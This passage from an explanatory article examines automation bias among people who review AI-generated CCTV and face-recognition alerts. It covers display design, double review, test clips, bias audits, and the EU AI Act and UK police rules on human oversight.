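Hiding the score in the clip window isn't enough if the queue reveals it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a worklist that showed, before anyone opened an examination, whether the AI had classed it as normal. Some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, partly to make it easier to work with colleagues who didn't use that viewer. As a result, the researchers had to change their analysis plan. A control room that hides the score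 but colours high-scoring alerts red would have much the same problem.

Showing face-search candidates in random order stops reviewers from giving the software's first choice the most attention. Stewart and Kukucka also suggest showing candidates one at a time, so that reviewers don't just choose the closest resemblance, and reminding reviewers that the person they are looking for may not be on the list. In tests with fingerprint lists, a candidate's position changed how long examiners looked at it, but the evidence on whether position affected errors was mixed. Shuffling has almost no drawback when there are three faces, but in a list of hundreds it could put the right face near the bottom, where a tired reviewer might give it little time.

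Shuffling a live queue could do far more harm. In the earlier example, a reviewer who could open only 120 of the 200 alerts an hour, in no useful order, caught 40.5% of all events. If sorting by score put 90% of the real alerts among the first 120, she would catch about 61%. Shuffling makes sense for faces in a search of recorded footage, but not for a live queue that nobody can finish.

### How often the alerts have been right

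A reviewer who doesn't know how often alerts are right can set her criterion too low or too high. The screen could show "21 of the last 270 alerts of this kind needed a response", preferably with a separate count for each camera or group of similar cameras.

False alarms have to be counted at the site itself, because a supplier's benchmark result gives little warning of how badly a detector might perform there. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested off-the-shelf anomaly detection on surveillance video and found that it did no better than chance on datasets other than the one it had trained on. With thresholds low enough to catch 90% of anomalous frames, the median number of false alarms was about 32,000 an hour, which at ten frames a second is almost 90% of all frames. A real system would merge neighbouring frames into one alert, so reviewers would see fewer alerts than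 that, but a detector that flags so much of the footage would still not help them.

Telling people how accurate a system is may not change their behaviour much. In the British face-matching experiments, a good system raised people's accuracy by about seven points whether or not they knew how good it was. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even when they had heard that the system was unreliable. A site-specific count that reviewers see every day may still help, but these results are a reason to expect only a modest benefit.

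A badly designed count could make the bias worse. In the station example, 20 of 100 alerts were correct, but the reviewer forwarded 35. A display based on her decisions would show 35%, which could lead the next reviewer to trust the alerts more and forward even more of them. A better count would use what patrols found, or what people decided when they saw the clips without the alert.

Small counts are also unreliable. If none of a camera's last 20 alerts needed a response, the true share that need one could still be as high as about 14%. Even when the count is accurate, a reviewer who reads that nine in ten alerts are irrelevant may start dismissing the relevant ones too.

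### Marking what triggered the alert

A box on the footage draws the reviewer's eye, so leaving it out should make her search the whole frame. The screen can show the box immediately, after she has watched the footage once without it, or only when she asks for it.

Misplaced marks can cause misses, as when the airport screeners overlooked knives, but also false alarms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers judge 20 brain scans for aneurysms with and without AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the marks, but in only 23% when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm on the same scans. The figure fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to conclude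 that experience gives full protection.

If the box were never shown, reviewers would miss events when the object is small or they are watching several videos, because boxes helped people find more events in the experiment with 16 animations. If there is time, showing the footage once without the box and then again with it is a reasonable compromise.

Huegli and colleagues also suggest giving screeners clear instructions. Screeners told to look at the rest of the image after checking the box would have to overcome a strong habit, since the eye-tracking research cited in the paper found that people mainly inspect the marked areas. Removing the box once the reviewer has dealt with it and replaying the clip may work better.

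### Earlier footage and other cameras

Earlier footage and other camera views give the reviewer new evidence about an ambiguous movement. The clip could start when the person or bag first came into view, with footage from the nearest cameras shown beside it. She can watch two minutes of earlier footage in 15 seconds at eight times normal speed.

A view from a second camera can help a great deal. An alert like the French ones has a 21 in 270, or 7.8%, chance of needing a response. Suppose that from the second view, the reviewer recognises 80% of real events and mistakes 10% of harmless ones for real. If the event also looks real from that view, the chance rises to about 40%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to about 2%. This assumes that the second camera's errors are independent of the first's. Replaying the same clip wouldn't have this effect.

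Mastrianni and colleagues found that when an AI only organised patient information, without recommending anything, clinicians' decisions were not significantly better than with no AI. But the display summarised information the clinicians were already receiving, so the result is weak evidence against showing a reviewer footage she hasn't seen.

The main drawback is that staff spend more time watching footage of people who have done nothing wrong, which also reduces those people's privacy somewhat. The footage should also come without captions, because an opening caption such as "suspect arrives 13:58" would restore the label that the control room removed from the alert.

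### Asking for one innocent explanation

A reviewer who has already seen a weapon in a blurred shape may not think of anything else it could be. The screen could have a field where, before passing the clip on, she enters one harmless explanation and why she rejects it. For a suspected car thief, she might type "waiting for a lift, but has tried three car doors". *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues more broadly that decision support should help people test hypotheses, whereas most of it explains only the machine's decision.

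Tests of prompts and training that encourage reflection have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes two such tests in medicine, neither involving AI. Mental health professionals who learned about common reasoning errors made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children, but medical students who learned cognitive forcing strategies didn't make fewer diagnostic errors.

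The record is no better for decisions made with AI. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. This null result is hard to dismiss because assessing the risk of violence is closer to judging whether someone looks suspicious than solving a logic puzzle is. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing measures can even make automation bias worse.

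People also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, cites earlier evidence that the most effective measures were often those users found frustrating or cumbersome. Mastrianni and colleagues mention eye doctors who objected to a system that prompted them to justify certain decisions. Control-room staff who had to give reasons might soon type "n/a" every time. Asking only before the reviewer forwards a clip would limit the annoyance. If she forwards 35 of 100 alerts and the question takes ten seconds, it adds about six minutes, compared with 17 if it appears for every alert.

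But if she can avoid a question by dismissing the clip, the question will also make her miss more relevant clips. If it lowers her false-alarm rate on the 270 French alerts from 40% to 30% and her hit rate from 95% to 90%, she forwards about 25 fewer irrelevant clips and one fewer relevant one. That is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. The question does less harm if she treats it as a reason to look again. For example, if she writes "the owner may be at the coffee stall", she knows which camera to open next.

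### Seconds for a gun, minutes for a bag

People in a hurry tend to stick with whichever verdict came first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw an AI's prediction at the start and moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. They also describe one by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and were more likely to switch to it when they had more time. The order of information therefore has the most influence in emergencies, when delay also does the most harm.

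The measures that suit a possible gun and an abandoned bag differ accordingly:

| Measure | Possible gun | Abandoned bag |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement before the reason | Leave out | Use, with a "can't tell" button |
| Event name | "Possible handgun, unconfirmed" | "Bag alone for 64 seconds" |
| Score | Hide | Hide, or show after the first judgement |
| How often alerts have been right | Teach in training | Show after the first judgement |
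| Box | Show at once, beside the full frame | Show after one unmarked viewing |
| Earlier footage | Loop the last few seconds | Start when the bag arrives |
| Other cameras | Open the nearest one automatically | Look for the owner |
| Innocent explanation | Practise in training | Ask before passing the clip on |

These are judgements rather than test results, and local circumstances can change them. For example, a bag should get the faster treatment if somebody has phoned in a threat.

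In the gun column, the reviewer sees the label and the box immediately. This biases her more, but it saves time, and she might not find a small gun without them. A few seconds of checking can still be worth the delay. Fewer than 1% of the alerts in Baltimore County required a call to the police, so a five-second look at a second camera would delay the response to about one real emergency in every 100 alerts, and would give the reviewer five more seconds to stop a needless armed response in the other 99. She shouldn't wait if people on the screen are running from gunfire.

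Staff could also act before the reviewer finishes checking. They could lock an outer door or put a patrol on standby while she looks at the second camera, provided the step is easy to reverse and her cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

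## Second reviewers, test clips, audits and legal duties

Reviewers can still be biased after a screen redesign if managers punish only missed events, or if nobody tells reviewers which alerts were wrong. Managers and lawmakers have to fix those problems. A manager's most obvious option is to add a second reviewer.

### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict

Suppose a control room acts on an alert only if two reviewers accept it, and each of them accepts 20% of false alerts. If they judge independently, they both accept 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the false alerts. If the second reviewer always follows the first, the pair accepts 20%, the same as one reviewer alone. If the second follows the first reviewer on half of the alerts and judges the other half independently, the pair accepts 12%.

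The double check also loses real events. If each reviewer recognises 90% of relevant alerts, both recognise only 81%. For the 270 alerts from the French trial, the options would compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Relevant alerts accepted, out of 21 | Irrelevant alerts accepted, out of 249 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 19 | 50 |
| Two independent reviewers, both must accept | 17 | 10 |
| Two reviewers, the second always follows the first | 19 | 50 |
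| Two independent reviewers, either can accept | 21 | 90 |

Requiring both reviewers to accept an alert prevents about 40 needless responses but means missing about two additional relevant alerts. That is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 21 times as bad as a needless response. A missed gun may well be that much worse, so the control room could respond to a possible gun when either reviewer accepts the alert.

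Two reviewers are never fully independent, because they look at the same footage. If each accepts 20% of false alerts and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both accept 12%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Both may also see the software's label. If the label leads each to accept 40% of false alerts, both accept 16% even if neither knows what the other decided.

If the second reviewer receives only clips that the first one accepted, she will know his verdict even if the screen hides it. The control room could also send her an equal number of clips that he dismissed, without saying which are which. With the French alerts, she would see about 138 clips instead of 69. The extra 69 would contain less than one relevant clip on average, so their main purpose is to keep her from guessing his verdict.

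### People check less when somebody else is checking

*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a task when sharing it than when working alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested for it with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. Participants did two other tasks while an automated system diagnosed the state of reaction chambers, and they could check each diagnosis against the raw data. Some worked alone, while others believed they shared the checking with a partner at the next workstation and that only the team's result would count.

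People working alone fully checked about 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, compared with 85 for people with a partner. The gap widened over the 48 minutes. Together, the two partners covered 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two independent people who each checked as often as the solo participants would have covered about 137. If half of the participants worked in pairs, there were only nine pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

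*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two experiments in which the automation failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When people sharing the task expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as those working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also reports that people who thought a crewmate was monitoring checked less and were more likely to miss unexpected failures.

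Adding more people may not help. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan in which each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

Camera reviewers might loaf less than these participants, who could skip a check and move on to another task. A reviewer has to give an answer before she sees the next clip, although she can answer without looking properly. If two independent reviewers each accepted about 45% of false alerts, both would accept the same false alert about 20% of the time, which matches one careful reviewer who accepts 20%. Loafing alone would therefore have to be severe to cancel out the benefit of a double check. Telling reviewers that their individual verdicts count should reduce loafing further.

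### Test clips with known answers

Airports test their screeners with *threat image projection*. Software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then displays a message after the screener answers, explaining that the weapon was artificial. The airport can then measure how many of these weapons each screener finds. Screeners also see weapons more often than they would from passengers' bags alone, which should counter the tendency to miss rare targets.

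A control room could do something similar with camera clips. It could take known events from staged scenes or old incidents, and known non-events from alerts that a patrol checked and found to be harmless. It needs both kinds, because a reviewer who accepts everything would score perfectly on a test containing only events. If a reviewer forwards a test clip, the system has to stop the message before it reaches a patrol.

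Test clips are hard to hide in a live queue because reviewers may notice that it is raining in the clip but sunny outside, or that the same actor has appeared three times in a week. Reviewers who recognise a test will probably try harder, so their results would overstate their usual performance. For live alerts, the control room could stage events in front of its own cameras, for example by leaving a bag on a platform. Staged events also test the software. If it raised an alert for 33 of 50 staged bags, its estimated recall would be 66%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 53% to 79%.

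Reviewers should sometimes see clips that triggered no alert, or nobody will find the events that the software missed. Random sampling is a slow way to find them. In the station example, 9,900 clips without an alert contained ten abandoned bags, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. A sample of the same size taken from clips that scored just below the threshold should contain more.

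### Measuring the bias during normal work

The control room can measure the label's effect by randomly showing or hiding it on each test clip. Reviewers know that the software selected everything in the queue, so a hidden label gives them no reason to think the clip is harmless. If they accept more harmless clips when the label is visible, it has biased them. Each comparison should cover only one type of alert, because an event name can be informative if, say, fence alerts are right more often than bag alerts.

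Clips that triggered no alert should go in separate sessions. If unlabelled clips might be ordinary footage, reviewers have good reason to expect nothing in them and to treat them differently from labelled clips.

Suppose the test gave these results:

| | Label hidden | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Known harmless clips accepted | 60 of 300 (20%) | 84 of 300 (28%) |
| Known events accepted | 88 of 100 (88%) | 92 of 100 (92%) |
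| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.02 | 1.99 |
| β | 0.71 | 0.44 |

Sensitivity is almost the same in both columns, so the label mainly loosened the reviewers' criterion. The false-alarm rate rose by eight percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 15. An eight-point rise across the 249 irrelevant French alerts would mean about 20 more needless responses. The four extra hits could easily be due to chance.

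The number of harmless clips the control room needs in each column, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the false-alarm rates without and with the label. For 20% and 28%, n is about 443, or 886 judgements in total. The 300 in the example were therefore too few to rely on, even though they happened to reveal a difference. For 20% and 25%, n is about 1,090.

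If six reviewers each judged ten harmless test clips per shift, the control room would reach 886 judgements within 15 shifts. At 30 seconds a clip, the test would take each reviewer five minutes a shift. One reviewer alone would need about 89 shifts to make as many judgements. A manager could therefore learn how a label affects the whole team within weeks, but would need months to learn how it affects one person. Each reviewer should see about as many clips with the label as without it, so that one lenient person doesn't distort the comparison.

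### Thresholds, feedback and training

Once managers know their reviewers' error rates, they can choose a software threshold that suits the software and staff together. They should also tell reviewers whenever it changes. If a lower threshold cuts precision from 20% to 10%, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best β rises from 4 to 9, so a reviewer should require more than twice as much evidence from the picture. If nobody tells her about the change, she will probably keep using her old criterion.

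Reviewers also need to know what happened after they passed a clip on. But a patrol can report back only on the alerts it receives, so a reviewer hears about her false alarms and almost never about her misses. This could gradually make her too reluctant to pass clips on.

Someone could recheck a sample of the clips a reviewer dismissed, but few of those clips would be relevant. A reviewer who recognised 90% of the relevant French alerts and accepted 20% of the irrelevant ones would dismiss about 201 clips, including two relevant ones. Rechecking 20 of those clips would find at least one relevant clip only about 19% of the time. The reviewer would learn much sooner that she was missing events if her queue included test clips of known events.

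Training can show staff the software's mistakes before they learn to trust it. A course could include clips in which the software classified a coat as a bag or a phone as a gun, and clips in which it drew a correct box around one object while something more serious happened at the edge of the frame. Reviewers would practise looking at the whole frame again after dealing with the box.

Practising with an error-prone detector doesn't guarantee that people will handle its errors well. The airport screeners had done so and still missed knives. A course also has to avoid teaching the wrong error rate. One in which half the alerts are correct shows people what mistakes look like, but leaves them expecting far better alerts than the French ones, of which 8% were relevant.

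### When dismissing an alert is the riskier choice

A reviewer may accept bad alerts because of how her employer treats mistakes. Suppose the town considers a missed event 20 times as bad as a needless response. She should then forward any clip with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of being relevant. But if she could lose her job over a miss and would face at most a complaint over a wasted patrol, a miss may be 100 times as bad for her. She would then forward any clip with more than about a 1% chance of being relevant.

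A reviewer may agree with an alert even when she knows it is probably wrong. One reason may be that agreeing feels safer, because if she overrules the software and a crime follows, the mistake is entirely hers. This isn't automation bias in the strict sense, so reminding her about bias won't help.

Managers could use test clips to judge reviewers on both hits and false alarms, while allowing that a sensible dismissal will sometimes turn out to be wrong. But they shouldn't reward or punish anyone for a handful of tests, because chance can make the same reviewer look excellent one week and careless another. A reviewer who accepts alerts on 20% of harmless clips on average will accept none in a set of ten about 11% of the time, and four or more about 12% of the time.

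### Audits by the group affected

Software errors and reviewer errors can combine against the same people. Suppose the software raises a false alert for 1 in 1,000 passers-by from one group and 2 in 1,000 from another, and reviewers accept 20% of the false alerts about the first group and 30% of those about the second. People in the second group are then three times as likely to face a needless response. An audit of the software alone would find only the twofold difference in false alerts.

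Such an audit would need about 1,800 irrelevant alerts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 20% and 30%, if one in ten of those alerts concerned a minority group. The control room could get an answer sooner with staged clips. Actors from different groups would walk up to the same parked car and do the same thing, and each reviewer would see a random selection of the clips. The British operators of the 1990s targeted black people disproportionately without any software, so there is good reason to test the reviewers too.

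Official audits have mostly examined the technology and data handling. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited five police forces and issued 107 recommendations in August 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. The regulator found better compliance for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, in which police compare a face from an existing image with a database. It also raised concerns about demographic differences in the algorithm used for retrospective searches.

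### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. The European Commission's *Article 14* page contains the text as amended in July 2026.

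Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires suppliers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output. Awareness is a weak remedy, since people in several experiments followed wrong advice even after researchers had warned them about it. The article sets no maximum false-alarm rate for reviewers and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure it.

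The power to override helps more, provided the reviewer can use it without asking permission or fearing for her job. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports experts' view that human oversight can't solve every problem and depends on the person having enough AI literacy, training and authority.

A stricter rule applies to *remote biometric identification*, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data such as their faces with a reference database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Unlike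 a private company, a police force might therefore need only one person to confirm a match, even though its mistakes can lead to an arrest.

"Separately" suggests that each person should judge independently, but the article doesn't explicitly forbid the second person from knowing the first verdict. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that one of the two can be the person operating the system. If a colleague hears the operator say "that's him" before checking the match, the two might still claim to have met the requirement, although their joint error rate could be close to that of one person. Even if they don't confer, both know that the software has reported a match.

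### Which cameras the Act covers, and when

Under the European Commission's current reading, most video analytics alerts fall outside these rules. The table combines the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) with examples from its *Law Enforcement* and *Biometrics* pages.

| What the camera system does | High-risk? | Two-person rule? |
|---|---|---|
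| Compares faces in stadium footage with a database after an incident | Yes | Yes, subject to the exception |
| Compares a fugitive's stored gait with footage from transport hubs | Yes | Yes, subject to the exception |
| Flags "aggressive posture" on police body cameras from gait, posture and face | Yes, as emotion recognition | No |
| Detects weapons or suspicious parcels | No | No |
| Detects running, raised arms or a fighting stance without identifying anyone | No | No |
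| Detects people on railway tracks with thermal cameras | No | No |
| Follows a fleeing suspect by clothing colour and body outline | No | No |

Some of these systems could still be high-risk if they had other functions, such as biometric ones. But it is odd that an "aggressive posture" alert is on the high-risk list and a "fighting stance" alert is not. The Commission reasons that the body-camera system infers anger, while the other system detects a movement. A reviewer may see the same man with his fists up in both cases, and either label could influence her.

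The high-risk rules don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, including biometrics and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

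A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. A police force that installs face recognition in early 2027 might therefore not have to meet Article 14 until August 2030.

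### Police rules in the UK

The EU Act does not cover UK police. They follow general law, national guidance from the College of Policing and their own force's policy, a combination the Home Office calls "a vast patchwork system". Officers using live facial recognition are supposed to verify an alert before acting on it, and Suffolk Constabulary repeated this when it announced new deployments for November 2026.

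The Metropolitan Police's system had confused Shaun Thompson with his brother. He and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy in court. The High Court dismissed the challenge in April 2026 and found that the revised policy put sufficient legal constraints on the technology. A policy can meet that legal standard even if officers check matches poorly.

On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced an independent watchdog for police use of the technology. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the watchdog will be able to pause deployments, and that forces will have to provide evidence from independent tests that the technology doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race. The watchdog will also consult on a new code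 of practice.

The code could require forces to publish the number of alerts that officers reject. Four operations in Southampton scanned 61,394 faces and led to 20 confirmed alerts and nine arrests. Those figures don't show how many wrong alerts officers rejected, or how many of the 20 confirmed alerts were correct.

### Does a duty of human review work if the reviewer is biased?

Alvi Choudhury's arrest is a good reason to doubt that a human check will catch a false match. In January 2026, a retrospective face search wrongly linked him, a software engineer from Southampton, to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. Police handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said that its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest, so a human check took place and failed to catch the error. The force also acknowledged in writing that bias in the technology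 may have led to the arrest. Biometric Update reports that Choudhury is claiming damages.

A duty of review can even increase the number of mistakes if it encourages wider use of the software. Suppose a town will tolerate 50 needless responses a month. Without reviewers, it sets the threshold high enough that the software raises only 50 irrelevant alerts. With reviewers, it lowers the threshold until there are 249 irrelevant alerts, because it expects the reviewers to accept only 20% of them, or about 50. If the label makes them accept 40%, the town gets about 100 needless responses, which is twice its limit and twice as many as it would have had without reviewers, though it would also catch more real events.

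The case for the duty is that a biased reviewer still stops many errors. If the town used the lower threshold without any reviewer, it would respond to all 249 irrelevant alerts. A reviewer who accepted 40% of them would stop about 149. If she also accepted 95% of the 21 relevant alerts, she would wrongly reject only about one. In the face-matching experiments, people were no less accurate when they used a system that was wrong almost half the time, so they can ignore bad advice to some extent. The duty also means that an identifiable person has the authority to reject an alert and can later explain why she accepted it.

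Both arguments can be right, because they compare the biased reviewer with different alternatives. If the software will run at the same setting anyway, requiring a human check is almost certainly better than letting the software send patrols by itself. But if people accept the system only because of the check, the check has to work about as well as they believe. Lawmakers mostly seem to be in the second situation, since they offer human review as a safeguard when they permit these systems.

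The law should therefore require operators to show that their review works. For example, it could require them to publish their reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates on test clips, with and without the label, before they expand a system or lower its threshold.
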